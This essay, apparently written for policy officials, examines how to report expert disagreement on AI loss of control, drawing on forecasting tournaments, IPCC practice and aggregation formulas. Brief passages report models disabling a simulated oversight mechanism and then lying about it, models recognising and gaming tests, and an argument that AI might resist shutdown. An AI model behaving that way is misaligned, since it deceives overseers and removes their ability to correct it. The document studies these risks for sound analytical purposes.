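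- **Propensity.** The systems would also have to use those abilities against people's wishes. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.
- **Deployment.** People would have to put the systems where they could do serious damage, for example in charge of cloud computing or a power grid.

The chapter also identifies two kinds of sceptic. Some think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, so evidence that models can work autonomously for longer and more reliably should worry them. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, and they should worry if models can tell when researchers are testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models are getting better at both.

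The International AI Safety Report's chapter on loss of control cites six references for the claim that some experts think human extinction plausible, and four for the claim that others disagree. That is a much better balance than in the UK discussion paper, which cited one magazine article for the sceptics' view. Still, the chapter gives no survey result and no probability of losing control, and it lists "uncertainty estimation" as one of the main gaps in the evidence.

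### What the executive summary leaves out

Bengio and colleagues leave most of this out of the executive summary. They define loss of control, state that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it but are improving, and add that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. They do not mention that experts disagree about whether loss of control will ever happen.

The report's summary treats jobs differently from loss of control. It says that economists disagree about how large the effects on jobs will be, and it gives both positions. Some expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, and others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Lack of space cannot explain the difference, because the chapter on loss of control reports the disagreement there in a sentence of only eleven words.

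As a result, the summary includes the limits of present systems, which experts agree on, but omits the danger from future systems, which they dispute. A minister might conclude that there is no dispute, or that the risk is small because it is not here yet. In 2024, Bengio included both the disagreement and its causes in a summary. For a briefing based on the 2026 edition, the "key information" box at the start of the chapter is a better source of wording than the summary.

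### Why economists disagree about jobs

The section on jobs comes closest to following the "where and why" rule. Bengio and colleagues begin with the effects already observed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but several others found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT appeared, while another study of freelance work found that demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

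Bengio and colleagues then explain why economists who know these results still expect different futures. Economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people can, whether it will create enough new kinds of work, and how quickly it will be adopted. Slow adoption would give workers and governments time to adjust. They suggest watching adoption rates, wages in each occupation and the skills that employers ask for, which a minister can do without deciding which economist to trust.

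Later evidence complicates this explanation. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a large forecasting exercise on how much AI will add to productivity. Economists' median forecast for US productivity growth in 2030 was 1.2% a year, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. But most of the disagreement was between experts considering the same rate of AI progress, so they would still disagree about AI's economic effects even if they knew how fast it would improve.

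Both accounts may be right. Bengio and colleagues ask whether AI will "eventually" replace most human work, while the forecasts stop at 2030, and adoption may matter more over that shorter period. Still, the exercise shows that researchers can check a claim about why experts disagree by giving them all the same assumption and seeing whether their answers move closer together. The same test would work for loss of control. Researchers could ask experts to assume that AI systems will have all the necessary capabilities by 2035, and see how much disagreement remains.

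### Forecasts and scenarios for 2030

The forecasts that Bengio and colleagues added in 2026 are about AI capabilities and their use. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would score at least 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. They expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 in the median scenario, and self-driving vehicles to still be in limited use.

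Participants in a pilot study estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This question bears more directly on the debate about losing control, because AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to react. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

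None of these forecasts gives a probability of catastrophe, although the institute asked for one in its 2022 tournament. The pilot study shows that Bengio and colleagues were willing to print different answers from different groups, along with an assumption that changed those answers. They could have presented estimates of catastrophe in the same way, with a warning that nobody can check their accuracy.

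The mathematics forecast already looks too low. The United Nations panel reported that the best FrontierMath score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. If the two sets of problems are comparable, AI passed the experts' mark for 2030 within months of the Report's publication. This is a good argument for precise forecasts, because readers can see that the experts underestimated AI, and by how much. Readers could not have found a similar error in a vague statement such as "many experts expect substantial progress".

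The OECD's four scenarios describe what AI might be able to do in 2030:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer but cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
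| Progress continues | Finish many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise their own strategic goals | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities. They cover a wider range than the five in Annex A because they include one in which AI hardly improves. However, they describe only capabilities and do not estimate how likely a catastrophe would be in each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar to that in the study described earlier, by asking experts for separate estimates under slow and rapid progress.

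Events have also made some of the four scenarios less plausible than others. In the first, progress halts after 2025, but by July 2026 the United Nations panel had found that improvement had not slowed and might be accelerating. A briefing that still presented all four as equally plausible would overstate the uncertainty.

### What could transfer from climate assessments

The UK government took inspiration for its rules from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors summarise climate research for governments. The largest difference is who controls the summary. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while its authors check that each change is consistent with the chapters. Governments have no such power over the International AI Safety Report because the Chair makes the decisions and their nominees only advise.

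Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss a summary that its own delegates accepted. It also lets a few governments insist on weaker wording, and it takes time. AI assessments already lag behind the technology. Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were much better than any previous ones, and Bengio had to add a note that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. An IPCC assessment cycle usually lasts more than five years, so line-by-line approval would transfer badly to AI.

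The IPCC's way of rating its findings is more promising. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They add a likelihood term, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, only if they can justify a number.

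Bengio and colleagues do not use this scale. Applied to four statements based on their 2026 edition, it might look like this:

| Statement | Evidence | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals use AI-generated content for fraud | Robust | High |
| Today's AI systems could not cause a loss of control | Medium | High |
| AI has not yet reduced overall employment | Medium | Medium |
| Future AI systems will probably escape human control | Limited | Low |

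These ratings are only illustrative, and specialists might change several of them. A minister could still see quickly that the second and fourth statements have very different support. The executive summary includes the second but not the dispute over the fourth. The scale would also separate subjects where experts agree on little evidence from those where they disagree despite plenty of it. More research may help where evidence is scarce, while the disagreements may need a closer look at the experts' assumptions.

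A field that is split down the middle and one with a large minority might both get a "low" agreement rating, and the rating does not show how extreme the dissenters' views are. "The Limits of Consensus", a 2007 paper in *Science* by Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, argued that the IPCC's search for consensus drew attention to expected outcomes and could hide more extreme possibilities. That year's IPCC report, for example, projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists did not understand well enough to estimate but which could have made the rise much larger.

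The 2026 edition's move from three groups to two has a similar effect, whether or not a search for consensus caused it. The sentence no longer mentions the most worried experts, and a government planning for the worst case most needs to hear from them. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted assessments to describe the range of views among their own authors. Bengio could do this with little effort by asking the Report's 100 or so contributors the same few questions in confidence and publishing all the answers. The contributors are not a representative sample of AI researchers, but officials would at least know how much the people behind the Report disagree.

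The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies, a practice the International AI Safety Report could easily adopt. Readers could then see whether an AI company had asked for softer wording and how the writers responded. Some reviewers might be less frank as a result, so the Chair would have to decide whether the openness was worth it.

### The UN panel and the Singapore Consensus

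The UN General Assembly established its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus, but its 40 members did this unevenly in their first report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July. On the economy, they reported that some forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity below 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output grows roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. On loss of control, their chapter on what the evidence shows says that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, but omits that some experts consider it implausible. The executive summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report has the same imbalance.

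In a disclaimer, the United Nations panel describes the text as a "broad consensus" of its members. Not all members endorse every point, but the panel names no dissenters. A first comprehensive report should follow in 2027.

Officials should also be careful about treating the two assessments as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least four more members of the UN panel have worked on the International AI Safety Report. If the documents agree, that may be partly because some of the same people worked on both.

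*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) focuses on what researchers should study rather than on probabilities. It quotes the three-group sentence from the January 2025 edition to show that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control. It then proposes measuring whether AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, and how often and why they use those capabilities against their developers' wishes. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support this research, even though they expect different results. A minister could fund it without choosing between their estimates, but would still have to decide what precautions to take before the results arrive.

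## Measuring the gap between superforecasters and domain experts

The UK papers and the International AI Safety Report describe experts as divided over catastrophe but don't measure the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute measured it in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It gave domain experts and superforecasters the same questions, offered them money for careful answers and let them argue for four months. At the end, the AI experts still thought extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

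### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but the table in the same post lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The experts worked on several kinds of risk, including nuclear war and pandemics. Only about 30 specialised in AI, and the "domain expert" medians for AI come from them alone.

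Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and in later stages debated the questions, wrote up the main arguments and revised their forecasts. The questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100, so the organisers could later check at least the short-range forecasts.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, since a forecast that correctly rules out extinction this century can't be scored until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had pointed to this "slow accuracy feedback" before the tournament began. For dates after 2030, the institute instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, with closer guesses earning higher scores. They could also win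 prizes for well-argued explanations. Because the scores depended on guesses about other people's answers, participants had only an indirect incentive to make their own extinction forecasts accurate.

### The two groups' figures

For the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or reduces the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians:

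| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither definition covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to AI. The 2023 survey of AI researchers included that outcome, so its median of 5% is not directly comparable to the 3% here.

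The size of the gap depends on the outcome and the date. By 2100 the experts' figure is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction, but for extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high. Both figures behind that last ratio are at or below 0.02%. The gap on catastrophe by 2100 has the smallest ratio in the table but is the largest in percentage points, at almost ten. A minister deciding how much to spend on precautions should give that gap more weight than the 200-fold ratio.

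The two groups were much closer on what to do. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total. These questions compared AI only with other catastrophes, so a finance ministry cannot use the answers to decide whether to take the money from hospitals. But an official who reports only the probabilities would leave out the groups' agreement on where extra resources should go.

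### Why four months of debate changed so little

Superforecasters and domain experts did little to change each other's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners. An ideal reasoner updates methodically on new evidence, and would normally move at least a little towards a hundred other thoughtful people on learning that they disagree. They attribute the result to participants looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and doing so more freely on distant questions because no result was going to prove them embarrassingly wrong.

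As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and that they overestimated how worried others were about the long range. Both findings fit the explanation, but the first also has a more charitable reading. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people has reason to expect something unusual by 2100 but not in the next two years. Both findings also concern only the worried participants, although the sceptics did not change their forecasts either.

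One participant who commented on the institute's announcement recalled that replies in the written comment threads often took more than a week, by which time the details of the question had faded from memory. The same person described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements properly. One reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people who could have made the case for worrying about AI had left.

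These are a few people's recollections, and better organisation might not have helped much. A later project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to discuss only AI, and they still ended about 20 percentage points apart. Officials have little evidence that a few good workshops will produce an agreed figure.

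### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates to compare the public's answers with those of the participants. It first asked them for percentages. Later, it asked the same people the same questions but had them complete the phrase "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, which ranged from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians were as follows.

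| Event by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

For AI, the second format lowered the median by a factor of 600,000, although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI in between. It seems likely that most of them had no number in mind and wanted to express something like "possible, but far-fetched". An answer of 1% or 2% looks low enough for that on a percentage scale, but far too high beside the odds of being struck by lightning or becoming president.

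The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. Several readers of its announcement wanted it to test them separately, for instance by giving the same rare events as percentages. The test also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe. The lower answer would make extinction by AI a hundred times less likely than death by lightning, and it is hard to imagine that many respondents had thought about the risk that way.

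The institute did not test whether experts are as easily swayed. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If a change of format lowered the experts' answers only tenfold, it would more than erase the eightfold gap between them and the superforecasters. The tournament's notes on the AI questions also quoted earlier estimates, including 5% and 10%, which may have drawn some answers towards those figures.

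A briefing should therefore say how researchers asked the question behind each figure it quotes, and should compare two figures only if both groups answered in the same format. The tournament's comparison meets this condition, since experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same way. A briefing should not include a statement such as "the public sees a 2% risk of extinction from AI", because the same people also gave 1 in 30 million.

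### Are the experts a worried sample?

If people who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it, specialists' estimates would be high even if the evidence were weak.

Recruitment for the tournament probably added to this effect. The organisers posted their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute cautioned that the experts who signed up were not representative of their fields.

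The figures for other risks also suggest that something more general than knowledge of AI contributed to the gap. Specialists gave a median of 0.55% for extinction through nuclear war by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.074%. That sevenfold gap is almost the same as the one for AI, even though both groups have had all their lives to read about nuclear weapons. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so some people may find human extinction easier to believe in than others do.

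Selection cannot fully explain the gap, though. Researchers recruited respondents to the 2023 survey through their AI publications, and the median estimate was 5%, for a broader outcome with no deadline. AI researchers therefore do not seem likely to agree with the superforecasters, even if the worried minority is excluded. Superforecasters are a selected group too. Hadshar notes that they form a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts with one another at length, which could make their views more alike than their number suggests. Skilled forecasters also do not always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, has published higher figures for AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters gave.

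### Base rates and the arrival of powerful AI

Superforecasters typically start from a base rate, which is how often something of the same kind has happened before, and then adjust it for what is special about the case. The base rate for human extinction is zero, and confident announcements that AI is about to transform the world have repeatedly been wrong.

The teams' written summaries contain both kinds of reasoning. Those who gave low estimates pointed to the poor record of past predictions about AI, and to experts who thought that further progress would need new breakthroughs. They also doubted that AI could kill nearly everyone, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would gain little from hunting them down, and people would fight back. Those who gave high estimates replied that AI had recently progressed faster than predicted, that it might improve itself until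 new means of attack became available, and that it would need to succeed only once. They also thought that an AI system pursuing almost any goal might try to stop people from switching it off.

If the groups disagreed mainly about whether powerful AI would arrive, asking both to assume that it will should bring their forecasts closer together. The organisers did something similar in a survey after the tournament. They asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, and defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform society to a similar degree.

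| Chance of extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100, caused by AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | just over 2 |

Both groups' estimates rose. The superforecasters' rose by a larger factor, so the experts' median was only about twice theirs once the question ran to 2200. But the experts' rose by more percentage points, which widened the gap from just under two points to four. Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive may therefore explain much of the ratio between the groups, but they still differ over how dangerous such AI would be. The comparison is rough, because few experts answered and the later questions didn't specify AI as the cause of extinction, but even the superforecasters' 3% is too high for a minister to call negligible.

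The argument about remote populations explains less of the gap than its prominence suggests. For 2100, the superforecasters' median for extinction is 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25% of theirs. These ratios are only a rough guide, since the person in the middle may differ between the two questions. Both groups apparently expected most AI catastrophes to leave many survivors. Their main disagreement was over whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

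### What each group's record is worth

Superforecasters earned their name by forecasting well on questions that were resolved within about two years, mostly in politics and economics. No one knows whether their skill extends to technology in 2100, and Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, has long been sceptical of anyone's long-range forecasts. The domain experts know more about AI but have no track record of forecasting that far ahead either.

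The finding that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on short-range questions is based on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), both groups did far better than the public, but neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue.

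The two groups tied on overall accuracy, but both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%.

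The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so the AI results alone don't show that experts are better forecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. They may have had real insight into AI, or they may have been enthusiasts in both fields and AI happened to advance quickly.

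The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views of the long-term risks, so the participants who had done best by 2025 were about as worried as the rest. Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people guess others' answers, did favour the sceptics. The fifth of the AI experts who scored best on it gave a median of only 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the median for the superforecasters as a whole. But that group was only five people. And the superforecasters guessed better than the experts only because they were good at predicting one another, as members of a close circle would be expected to be.

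An official can reasonably give domain experts more weight on how quickly AI will improve. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on how governments and armed forces would respond, and superforecasters have a better claim to expertise on that.

### The 2026 expert panel

The institute has since set up a standing panel that includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It surveys the panel regularly on the future of AI and puts the same questions to members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average conceals both, and reporting only the spread of the experts' best guesses would leave out the second,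 making the future look more predictable than they think it is.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about harm from AI on two very different scales. The smaller event was AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave this a median probability of 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

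Forecasting from base rates can explain this reversal. Industrial accidents and blackouts that kill 50 people have happened many times, so a forecaster who works this way will probably give them a high probability. The same method leads to a very low probability for an event that has never happened. Superforecasters were sceptical of the most extreme outcomes in 2022, and in 2026 they thought a serious AI disaster more likely than not, so an official would be wrong to describe them as relaxed about AI.

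The larger event was an AI catastrophe on the same scale as the tournament's. The experts' medians, including the two for 2100 given earlier, were:

| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best people) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each of these figures assumes a given pace of AI progress. The institute's written summary gives only the experts' medians for this event, so an official would need the superforecasters' medians from the full results before telling a minister whether the 2022 gap has narrowed. The 70% figure can't be used instead, because a group can expect a disaster that kills 50 people and still think one that kills 800 million is unlikely.

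A later post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), reports that the panel's experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without mentioning a pace of progress. The tournament's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5%. The 2050 figure is now less than half as high, even though AI advanced faster in the four years between than almost anyone had predicted. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people. The new panel draws on a wider range of professions, which supports the idea that recruitment inflated the experts' figures in 2022. It is also possible that economists and policy researchers worry less because they know less about the technology.

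### How quickly the figures go out of date

The tournament's participants submitted their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Much newer forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what the panel forecast for December.

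The same update shows that superforecasters have been changing their minds faster than experts. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked both groups how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Nine months later, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20, making the two groups' answers almost identical. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. Their median date for AGI, defined here as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which each group thought 80% likely.

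In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, which may explain part of the gap on extinction. If they no longer expect slower progress, their estimates of catastrophe may also have moved closer to the experts'. An official who quotes the 2022 gap as current opinion risks being out of date.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and then only slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected it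 to take until about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the selection may make forecasters who expected fast progress look more accurate. But Todd's own forecasts were among those that underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for several AI tests in 2025 were close to the results. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Todd also acknowledges that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

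The panel's answers connect underestimating AI's abilities with underestimating its dangers, though the two are different errors. An expert might consider only two possibilities, giving a 2% chance of catastrophe this century if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance, her overall estimate is 4%. If the events of 2026 persuade her that the chance is three in four, her estimate rises to 8%, even though she still thinks AI would be just as dangerous in each case. An old estimate can therefore be too low even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

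### A paragraph for a minister

The 2022 tournament still offers a direct comparison of the two groups on catastrophe, so a briefing can use it if the date is plain and the 2026 experts' figures stand beside it. The paragraph might read:

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median answer was 12% among 30 AI experts and 2% among 88 superforecasters, who are generalists with accurate records on questions up to about two years ahead. For extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. Four months of debate did not bring the groups together, though both would have given AI the largest share of any extra money for preventing global catastrophes. Neither group has a forecasting record on events this rare or this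 distant. On 38 short-range questions they were about equally accurate, but both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts were volunteers, and many had links to a movement already worried about AI. All the 2022 answers predate ChatGPT. In mid-2026 a broader panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

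## What a median, a mean and a pooled estimate do to the same answers

The tournament's headline figures were medians, but its organisers could have summarised the same forecasts differently. The choice hardly matters for most subjects, but it can change the figure for AI risk fivefold because some experts put the risk at a fraction of a percent and others at 50% or more.

Suppose ten experts give the following probabilities of an AI catastrophe this century: 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%.

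With an even number of answers, the median lies halfway between the middle two. Here those are 1% and 5%, so the median is 3%, an answer that none of the ten gave.

The mean is 16.8%, the total of 167.7 divided by ten. No expert gave that answer either, and seven of the ten gave lower ones. The three highest answers contribute 150 of the 167.7 points.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, an analyst turns each probability into odds, so that 10% becomes 9 to 1 against. The ten experts' odds against a catastrophe are 999, 999, 199, 99, 99, 19, 9, 4, 1 and 0.25 to 1. Their product is about 333 trillion, and its tenth root is 28.3. Odds of 28.3 to 1 against are a probability of 1 in 29.3, or 3.4%.

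| Summary | Formula for n answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | Middle answer, or halfway between the middle two | 3% |
| Mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 16.8% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Odds against: o = (1 − p) ÷ p. Pooled odds: O = the nth root of o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ. Pooled probability: 1 ÷ (1 + O) | 3.4% |

The geometric mean of odds gives much more weight to differences between small probabilities than the mean does. If one expert moves from 0.1% to 1%, the mean rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the geometric mean, the same move counts as much as one from 10% to 53%, because both multiply the odds by about ten.

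### Changing the panel

The median and the geometric mean are close together here, but they respond differently when the panel changes.

| Change to the panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3% | 16.8% | 3.4% |
| Three more experts join, all at 0.1% | 1% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Three more experts join, all at 80% | 10% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| One expert moves from 0.1% to one in a million | 3% | 16.8% | 1.7% |
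| One expert moves from 80% to 99% | 3% | 18.7% | 4.6% |

Three extra sceptics cut the median by two-thirds and the mean by about a quarter, although none of the original ten experts has changed their mind. Three extra pessimists more than triple the median. Whoever draws up the invitation list can therefore influence the result as much as whoever picks the formula. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% for the Harvard audience described earlier, close to the median, so the high figure came from who attended, and the choice between mean and median made almost no difference.

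A single answer of exactly 0% or 100% sets the geometric mean to that value, whatever the other experts say. If a panel gives both answers, the geometric mean is undefined. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had answers at both ends of the scale, so an analyst would have to replace them with values such as 0.01% and 99.99%, and the choice of values would affect the result.

### When the formula decides the policy

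Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit of money and would remove a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the measure saves p × 1/5 × 100 = 20p on average, which is more than it costs if p is above 5%.

An official who uses the mean of the ten answers, 16.8%, should recommend the measure, because it would save 3.4 units for every unit spent. An official who uses the median of the same answers, 3%, or their geometric mean should advise against it, because it would save only 0.6 units at the median and about 0.7 at the geometric mean.

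The calculation assumes that the minister is risk-neutral and so considers a 1% chance of losing 100 as bad as a certain loss of 1. Anyone who buys insurance is more cautious than that, and a cautious minister would act at a probability below 5%. It also assumes that all ten experts deserve equal weight and agree that the measure would remove a fifth of the risk. The result also depends on the assumed loss of 100. At the median, the measure becomes worthwhile once the loss exceeds 167, so a minister who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than that can approve it without deciding which summary is right.

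### Arguments for the three formulas

The best argument for the median is that a few bad answers cannot change it much. People filling in surveys misread questions and mistype numbers. If the expert who answered 80% had meant to type 8%, correcting the mistake would lower the mean from 16.8% to 9.6% and leave the median at 3%. But the 80% may be a considered warning from the person who knows most about the subject, and the median limits its influence just as much.

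The argument for the mean is that a minister who thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to have the right probability should adopt the average of their probabilities. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean using the example of a reader who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and cannot choose between them. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds is 3.2%.

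The mean also reflects how much the safety measure would save or waste. By their own figures, five of the ten experts would reject it, four would approve it and the one at 5% would be indifferent. A vote would go narrowly against it, and the median gives the same result. But the experts who reject it think the government would waste at most 1 unit, while the one at 80% thinks it would save 16. The average saving across all ten is 3.4, the same as the mean implies. For a risk-neutral minister who trusts the experts equally, this is a strong argument for using the mean.

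The mean's weakness is that one alarmed expert can keep it high. As long as one of the ten experts says 80%, the mean cannot fall below 8%, even if the other nine convince everyone else that the risk is zero.

Supporters of the geometric mean reply that an expert who says one in a million should have very strong evidence, and that the arithmetic mean throws this evidence away. That is fair if the expert is careful. But scientists sometimes report the tiny probability that comes out of a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong, and the geometric mean gives their overconfident estimates too much weight.

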